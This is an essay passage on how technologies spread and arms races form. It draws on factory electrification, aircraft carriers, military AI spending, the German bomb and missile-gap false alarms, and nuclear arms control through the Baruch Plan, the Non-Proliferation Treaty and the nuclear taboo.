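In the early 1880s a typical American factory had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Managers had to place the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

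Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes three steps away from this system. Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, and at first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. In the last step, "unit drive", manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

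| Year | Share of machine-driving power that was electric | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, gives a slightly higher starting figure, 10 per cent in 1900, and about the same final figure, 80 per cent in 1930.

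Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per hour grew by only 12 per cent, slightly less than in the decade before. Over the next ten years output per hour grew by 72 per cent, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, combine the two measures and find growth of less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, followed by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the boom was not confined to one or two leading sectors.

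Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved very little, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. Manufacturers gained much more by rearranging the factory. Once the shafts were gone, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and move heavy pieces with overhead cranes. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings and extend them without rehanging shafts. At the US Government Printing Office, separate motors cut the power needed per printed impression by 12 per cent when all the presses in a group were running. The chief electrician thought this saving trivial compared with the 15 per cent rise in the pressroom's output, which was worth $45,000.

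A manufacturer needed a different factory to get these gains, and most already owned one that worked. David and Wright think this largely explains the delay, since scrapping a serviceable plant did not pay. Unit drive also needed more motors, each strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of one motor driving the group. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and utility electricity did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in the plant.

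Electricity was only one of the causes of the 1920s boom. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright found that capital productivity rose faster in the industries that electrified more, which is good evidence that electricity mattered but doesn't show how much of the boom it caused.

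As Ding's theory predicts, a manufacturer who built a new plant in 1922 gained far more from electricity than one who hurried to buy a motor in 1890, without having invented anything or been early. The 1890 motor was just a cleaner way to turn the same old shafts. Because of this delay, a general-purpose technology may arrive in time to affect some contests between countries but not others. Electricity can't explain how the United States overtook Britain, because that happened before 1914, when most American machines still ran on steam or water.

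### Horowitz and the aircraft carrier

Armed forces also find some inventions hard to use. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains who adopts a new way of fighting by how much money it requires and how far a force must change its training, its careers and its idea of its purpose. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Horowitz expects a force to manage the organizational changes better if it spends money on experiments and defines its job broadly, and worse if it is old and has fixed habits.

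If a method is expensive but fits existing habits, rich powers adopt it and stay ahead. If it is cheap but needs a new kind of organization, a newcomer may do better than an established force. A method that is expensive and also needs a new kind of organization spreads slowly, and the few who master it can keep their advantage for a long time.

Carrier warfare is demanding in both ways. Britain's HMS Argus, which entered service in 1918, was the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. But Britain had put its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of its own aircraft until 1939. American officers meanwhile used war games and exercises at sea to find out what carriers were good for, and concluded that a carrier should launch as many aircraft at once as possible. On USS Langley, crews under Captain Joseph Reeves stopped taking each aircraft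 below deck after it landed and instead parked it at the front of the flight deck, behind a barrier. The ship could then operate more than twice as many aircraft.

Japan learned to use carriers together and sent six of them to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then Britain, which had developed carriers first, was no longer the leader. Its carriers fought effectively too, but they generally had fewer and older aircraft.

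Most navies never adopted aircraft carriers. Germany launched one in 1938 but never finished it. The Soviet Union relied for decades on submarines and missiles to threaten American carriers. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that rivals must adopt whatever gives a real advantage. The Soviet Union was still responding to competition, as a defender of that view could point out, but this means only that competition forces a government to respond and lets it choose how.

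Ding and Dafoe extend the argument to general-purpose technologies. Armed forces adopted electricity over several decades, in radios, searchlights, submarine motors and systems for aiming guns. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to support the other military uses of electricity. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

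Ding and Dafoe disagree on this point with Horowitz and others. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that such technologies spread quickly to weaker powers because private firms develop them and they are fairly cheap. Ding and Dafoe think a force needs a strong civilian industry behind it to use them fully. Both views could be partly right, since a weaker force can buy or copy one device quickly and still lack the engineers to adapt it for many other jobs.

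### Military AI and the defence budget

Scharre makes a similar argument about AI. The military AI spending he cited for fiscal year 2020 was about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent, and that countries were really competing over whose organizations could adopt the technology. In most technological changes of this kind, he said, getting the technology first or having the best version matters less than "figuring out the best ways of using it".

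The budget share is weak evidence, though. Nobody can count AI systems like battleships, private companies do most of the spending, and officials have to decide whether a drone is an AI project. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. AI's share also rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent of a growing budget in about five years, which means that spending grew by more than half. That growth would not meet Wallace's test for an arms race, but the low share doesn't show that rivals are relaxed.

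James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, rejects the phrase "AI arms race" on other grounds. He argues that governments before 1914 could see who was ahead by counting ships, while analysts of AI can select statistics to support almost any story. He expects the country that is best at creating and accommodating technological change to do better economically, but doubts that this will necessarily bring military strength.

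The larger change since 2021 is in what governments say and order. In 2021 Scharre advised states to avoid talk of an AI arms race because it might encourage others to cut corners on testing. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Lawfare reports that he also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame reports that in January 2026 he announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" fighting force. The administration's National Security Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, holds that AI "will decide the future of military power". Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in dual-use defence AI and its deployment are accelerating worldwide.

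Hegseth's orders suggest that the United States is racing to adopt military AI, even if it spends only about 1 per cent of its defence budget on it.

### Training, standards and testing

If use matters more than invention, a government should train many people to use the technology, and Ding would put this ahead of supporting a few elite laboratories. Firms can help as well. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free, because it had found that customers needed engineers as much as electricity.

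Standards and rules on particular uses matter for the same reason. Early electrical wiring started fires, and in 1897 American insurers, engineers and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code. The code set rules for installing wires safely but did not limit who could have electricity or how much they could use.

For armed forces, Scharre puts testing first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its managers were under pressure to meet deadlines and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous kind of airflow. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. A slow bureaucracy can still rush in this way. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

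Scharre also wants states to tell each other how they test AI, as far as secrecy allows, and to agree on codes of conduct. He thinks significant spending on safety would persuade a rival more than a statement of principles. These steps require much less of governments than a ban does, and none of them requires inspections of military bases. But they depend on good faith, which Scharre admits Russia or China might not show.

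### Fast adoption and catastrophe

Countries can be very good at spreading a harmful technology. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for about forty years before chemists warned about the ozone layer. By Ding's measures this was successful diffusion, and the countries that adopted CFCs fastest did the most damage. A defender of the fourth view can answer that adopting a technology well includes using it safely. That answer works for known dangers, such as electrical fires, but nobody in 1935 could have written a standard to protect the ozone layer.

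Competing to adopt a technology can also trap states in the same way as competing to have a weapon. The payoff table for two states deciding whether to adopt also applies to two states deciding whether to skip some tests. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Scharre points out that commanders have a self-interested reason to be careful, because they want weapons they can trust and forces they can control. But he thinks pressure to keep up could still push them to automate more than they would like.

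The theory's most serious problem is that it rests on technologies that could not cause a catastrophe by themselves, such as machine tools, electric motors and computers. A faulty motor in 1890 could burn down a factory. Electricity's slow spread frustrated economists, but it also made the technology safer by giving insurers and engineers decades to learn from such fires.

There was no such interval with nuclear weapons. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, and the bomb's effect did not depend on how many American firms had learned to use nuclear energy. It matters a great deal who gets such a weapon first and whether anyone gets it at all. Ding and Dafoe reasonably treat nuclear weapons as a narrow technology outside their theory, but AI may not fall clearly inside or outside it. If a single AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, it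 could cause its worst harm before most businesses had learned to use AI.

AI may also shorten the delay that the theory depends on. Factory owners had to wait for engineers to redesign their plants for electric motors, but an AI system that can do engineering work could help with its own adoption. Governments would then have less time to write standards and train people than they had with electricity.

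## Whether the rivals were really racing

A government that expects a technology to spread slowly can take its time, unless it thinks a rival is about to get it first. Such fears have sometimes been wrong. The United States hurried to build an atomic bomb because it feared a German bomb project that hardly existed, and it later worried about falling behind a missile force that the Soviet Union had not built.

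Beliefs about a rival matter most when both sides would prefer restraint. In the assurance problem described earlier, each side gets 5 if both refrain and 2 if both adopt. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose A's officials think there is only a 10 per cent chance that B will refrain. They can expect 1.4 from refraining and 2.2 from adopting, so they adopt. If B had meant to refrain, A gets 4 when it could have had 5. B then has good reason to adopt too, which leaves both sides with 2.

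A's false belief has now produced the race that A feared. A's officials will also find it hard to discover their mistake, because B's weapons look like proof that they were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the false belief would change nothing, because A would adopt anyway.

### The German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. Many people working on the Allied side thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Germany was also collecting heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The only use Allied scientists could think of for heavy water was a uranium chain reaction, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

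In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as able as his own colleagues and had reached the same conclusions. His warning also supported the faster American programme he wanted.

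German scientists knew that a bomb might be possible, but they judged it harder to build than the Americans did. The German army gave up control of the uranium project in early 1942 because it wanted research that would help in the current war. That June, as Compton was writing, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, heard that a bomb would take at least three or four years, and Germany decided against a large programme. Germany slowed down partly because its scientists underestimated the Americans, thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The United States sped up because it overestimated Germany.

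The German nuclear project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the American one cost about $2 billion. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never had a bomb programme. Nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function, though two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done the essential physics in a few days in 1940. The historian Mark Walker disagrees about the scientists. He thinks they made as much progress as they could with the materials they had, but he accepts that the German state never began the industrial effort a bomb required.

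The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Britain had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained.

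The American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who followed the Allied armies with a team investigating German science, examined papers captured in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

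By then the American project no longer depended on the German threat. About 125,000 people were working on it at its peak in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues think it had too much momentum for anyone to stop. The United States was also still at war with Japan, which had no bomb and no serious prospect of one. Many scientists had wanted the bomb as a deterrent, but it gradually became a weapon to use against Japan.

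In December 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group, left Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that his reason for being there disappeared when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Some colleagues told him they were staying because they were curious about the science, or because a bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers if they left. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

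Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos at that point, and even his reasons were probably mixed. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the biographer Andrew Brown argues Rotblat was partly pushed out, because the head of the British group wanted to avoid trouble with Groves over members who were not British citizens.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Senator John F. Kennedy took up the idea of a dangerous "gap". In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August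 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958), he put its most critical years at 1960 to 1964.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

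The CIA's internal history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), compares the February 1960 estimate with the number of Soviet launchers analysts later established.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Soviet Union had built few ICBMs because its first model was very large and used fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model. American analysts saw continued tests of the first missile and reasonably, but wrongly, expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely.

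American spy planes might have corrected the mistake in 1960, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The first usable satellite photographs arrived that August. By the summer of 1961, they covered enough of the country to show that it had only a few missile complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had also called the missile gap a hoax by then.

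The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers on 21 September 1961. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs, as well as submarines carrying Polaris missiles and, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*, 600 heavy bombers. The United States had never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

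### What false alarms cost

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) uses both cases to argue that governments should be slow to believe they are in a race. The bomb project took 0.4 per cent of American national output in 1944, which the country could have spent on other weapons. The project also gave Soviet spies secrets to steal, so the Soviet Union got its own bomb sooner. The rush for ICBMs brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

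Belfield and Ruhl accept that some races are real, and that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942 given how little they knew. They want governments to spend more on finding out what rivals are doing and to listen to dissenters. They think mistakes are especially likely with software, which outsiders can't easily inspect. For example, a government could fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that doesn't work.

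The missile case is a little weaker than they suggest. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who remembered the 1961 estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The declassified estimate was 10 to 25, and the figure of four came from later analysis. The United States had also made its first ICBM a top priority by 1955, two years before Sputnik, so fear of a gap can explain why the programme grew but not why it began.

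Better intelligence might not have stopped the American missile build-up either. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. The Kennedy administration still sped up Polaris and enlarged production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The United States had about 170 ICBMs by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*, and 1,054 by 1967. Officials found other reasons to continue after the original fear had faded, as they had with the atomic bomb.

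### Why a government may assume the worst

Groves could not prove that Germany had no bomb project, because his informants could only report not finding one, and they would have reported the same if a project were well hidden. He also thought the consequences of being wrong were unacceptable. Popp and colleagues give some support to the early fears, since they think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort in mid-1940.

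The payoffs show why a government in this position may race even when its rival is probably holding back. With the original numbers, A should refrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose instead that refraining while B adopts would be a disaster for A, scored at −7 rather than 1. If B refrains with probability *p*, A can expect 12*p* − 7 from refraining and 2 + 2*p* from adopting. Refraining is now better only if *p* is above 90 per cent, so an official who was 80 per cent sure that B was refraining would still do better to adopt.

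But this calculation assumes that B will keep refraining after A adopts. If B always responds by adopting, A ends up with 2 whatever B originally intended, and the threshold falls to 75 per cent. Belfield and Ruhl's argument is strongest when a rival is likely to respond this way, and weaker for the wartime bomb, because Germany knew too little about the American project to respond.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the fullest reply to the lesson many people drew from the missile gap. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) compared 51 predictions from American defence secretaries' annual statements with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the three years or so in which it had expected a missile gap. Even during those years, it overestimated Soviet ICBMs but greatly underestimated the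 shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force. In October 1963, American intelligence estimated that it had 105 to 120 operational launchers and about 220 under construction, according to a document the State Department later published. By 1972 the Soviet Union had around 1,500 ICBMs, well above the American total. A government that had concluded from the missile gap that Soviet threats were always exaggerated would have been badly wrong.

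Wohlstetter also doubted that overestimates necessarily speed up a race. A government may decide that a very large threat is too expensive to answer, as the defence secretary Robert McNamara did when he argued against a large missile defence system. An underestimate can encourage spending by making an ambitious programme look affordable.

His evidence counters the claim that the United States *always* exaggerated, but it doesn't show that exaggeration was harmless in 1957–61. The later Soviet build-up also doesn't show that Soviet leaders had been racing from the start. They wanted more missiles anyway, but they were also behind the United States, which was building quickly and, from October 1961, saying publicly that it was ahead. The dates alone can't show how much each motive mattered. Governments can also misread restraint, as Soviet officials did when they suspected that the United States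 had secretly kept its biological weapons after renouncing them.

### Telling a real race from an imagined one

A rival's boasts are poor evidence, because a weak state has good reason to exaggerate. Estimates from people with something to gain need similar care. The US Air Force, which would receive many of the new American missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs. In June 1961 the Army and Navy correctly put the number at "a few", but they also had reason to prefer a low figure, because they competed with the Air Force for money.

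Officials also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it probably would. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of the largest force Soviet factories could produce, and critics compared these with the forces the United States planned. Almost any industrial rival looks ahead in that comparison.

Scientific journals offered better evidence about Germany. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of these scientists were people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the German literature for the first few years of the war and found it reassuring. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported that the previous six months' papers gave little cause for alarm. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, noticed a German paper that suggested ignorance of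 a decisive point, but warned that the ignorance might be faked.

American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the lack of papers and, using only the journals in a library, correctly inferred that the United States was probably working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

A large programme also needs workers, factories and tests. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that 500 ICBMs might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of anything on that scale. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it knew of only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, yet the estimates remained far too high.

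Part of the problem was that the estimators were too strict in refusing to count the lack of firm evidence of missile sites as evidence that there were none. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes scattered at random, and American photographs covered a fifth of the possible locations. The chance of missing all ten would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), so finding none should have made a large force seem much less likely. The true chance of missing them was higher, because real sites were not scattered at random and analysts might not have recognized one. But by April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the known test range.

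Satellites improved the forecasts as well as the count. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and the Air Force predicted about 250; the later count was 91.

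## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

By the time the American atomic bomb was ready in July 1945, Germany had surrendered and only Japan was still fighting. On 25 July General Thomas Handy ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities, and further bombs as they became ready. American crews bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and, without a separate decision from Washington, Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the deaths by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

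On 10 August 1945, with a third bomb about a week from ready, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In a Gallup poll that month, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, and in a later poll by Elmo Roper nearly a quarter wished the United States had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. Truman held back even though no other country could retaliate and voters were not asking him to, but Japan had just offered to surrender, so he gave up little by waiting.

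### The Baruch Plan

For a few years after the war, governments seriously discussed giving up the bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people considered proposals that would normally have looked naive (summarized in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

The most important proposal came from a group of American advisers under David Lilienthal, including Robert Oppenheimer, in March 1946. They thought inspectors could never police plants that governments owned, because an inspector would have to guess whether the owner wanted fuel or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Banning national ownership of civil plants too would make military use easy to distinguish, because any government caught with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever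 it said the plant was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 with two changes. Violators would face certain punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

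The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first sign a ban on making, holding and using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check what anyone else was building.

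The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its failure to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

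A fairer plan might also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have given it up in exchange for a promise. The United States did not act as if it would soon give up the bomb either. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and it exploded two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The competitive view explains this episode well, since each government was willing to disarm only if the other went first.

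### Building up and setting limits

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000, according to Perkovich's *No Losers*. Both governments eventually saw that they were getting very little for their money. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more missiles. He expected that if he did, Kosygin would do the same, and both countries would face "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". Unlike the British planners of the Seistan railway, Johnson considered the possibility that neither side would build, and he proposed talks.

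The talks led in 1972 to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences, and to a freeze on the number of missile launchers. The freeze allowed each side to put several warheads on one missile, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Perkovich argues that to win support for limits from generals and senators, American presidents usually had to fund weapons that the treaty did not cover. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress" into more spending.

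The United States and Russia made much deeper cuts after the Cold War ended, and each now has roughly a tenth of the warheads it had at its peak. They are the only two of the nine nuclear-armed states that have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it. Article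 VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice.

Under International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, a government declares how much uranium and plutonium each site holds. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal stores and leave cameras running. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb.

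Sharing reactors helps restrict nuclear weapons, because a country that wants foreign fuel or equipment has to let inspectors in. But it may also help spread them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to end up with weapons, partly because other governments watched them more closely and could threaten to cut off their fuel. Both can be right, since civil help may tempt a government to start a weapons programme and also give outsiders a way to stop it. Nuclear power has grown slowly, so inspectors have had less to inspect than the treaty's drafters expected.

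The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq, a member that ran a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they visited only the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but governments can decline it.

Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. That helps explain why the treaty succeeded after the Baruch Plan had failed. The superpowers kept their own weapons and asked other countries to go without. Many of those countries also had a reason to agree. They faced an assurance problem, in which each could live without a bomb as long as its neighbours did, and inspections gave them some evidence of whether their neighbours were going without.

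### The bombs that nobody finished

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. This was more a warning than a prediction, but many officials at the time thought such a spread likely. There were probably seven nuclear powers by 1975, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, and there are nine today.

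Plenty of governments started down the road and turned back.

| Country | How far it got | Main reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bomb research and plans for plutonium, 1940s to 1960s | Cost to its other forces, opposition at home, hope of American help |
| South Korea | Tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium | American threats to the alliance, 1975–76 |
| Taiwan | Secret work on plutonium | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
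| Argentina and Brazil | Each built enrichment plants | Civilian governments, better relations, mutual inspections from 1991 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Fewer threats on its borders, wish to end its isolation, approaching end of white rule |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet arsenal, without control of the launch codes | American and Russian pressure, compensation, security assurances in 1994 |
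| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design | Sanctions, fear of attack, wish for normal relations, 2003 |
| Iraq | Large secret programme by 1990 | Defeat in the 1991 war, then inspectors |

Alliances did much to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons. South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Japan could rely, to different degrees, on American protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. These governments went without nuclear weapons of their own partly because an ally had them. They did show restraint, but they had a substitute, as refrigerator makers did when they gave up CFCs.

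Military force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded by expanding his weapons programme and hiding it better. The programme ended only after Iraq lost a war and went through years of inspections. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria, which had far fewer staff and resources than Iraq, never rebuilt it.

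Norms are the hardest cause to isolate. Swedish opponents of the bomb made moral arguments in the 1950s, but Swedish generals were also finding that it would take money from aircraft. Argentina and Brazil come closest to a pure case of rivals reassuring each other. Neither had an American security guarantee to replace a bomb, and each had good reason to stop once it could inspect the other.

The governments that felt most threatened mostly did not give up their pursuit of nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built the bomb, North Korea despite heavy sanctions. The record supports the view that restraint is common only among states that had another way to feel safe. Later events have made giving up nuclear weapons less attractive. Muammar Gaddafi, who had abandoned Libya's nuclear weapons program in 2003, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. Russia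 promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and became strong enough to hold back American leaders even when they had no reason to fear retaliation. Keeping the number of nuclear powers low doesn't explain why those powers have not used their weapons.

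Tannenwald starts with the Korean War. When Chinese troops drove back the American-led army in November 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. American officials worried that using the bomb on Asians a second time would turn Asian opinion against the United States. Truman never ordered its use. In March 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, agreed with his secretary of state that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Tannenwald takes this as evidence that the norm against using them already existed, because Eisenhower saw it as an obstacle.

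Officials also had military doubts about using atomic bombs in Korea. Planners wanted to save the bombs for a war in Europe, and practice runs over Korea in 1951 showed that crews rarely found large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them. Eisenhower had not accepted the taboo. In May 1953 he approved plans that included atomic weapons if the war had to be widened, but the fighting ended that July before he had to decide whether to use them.

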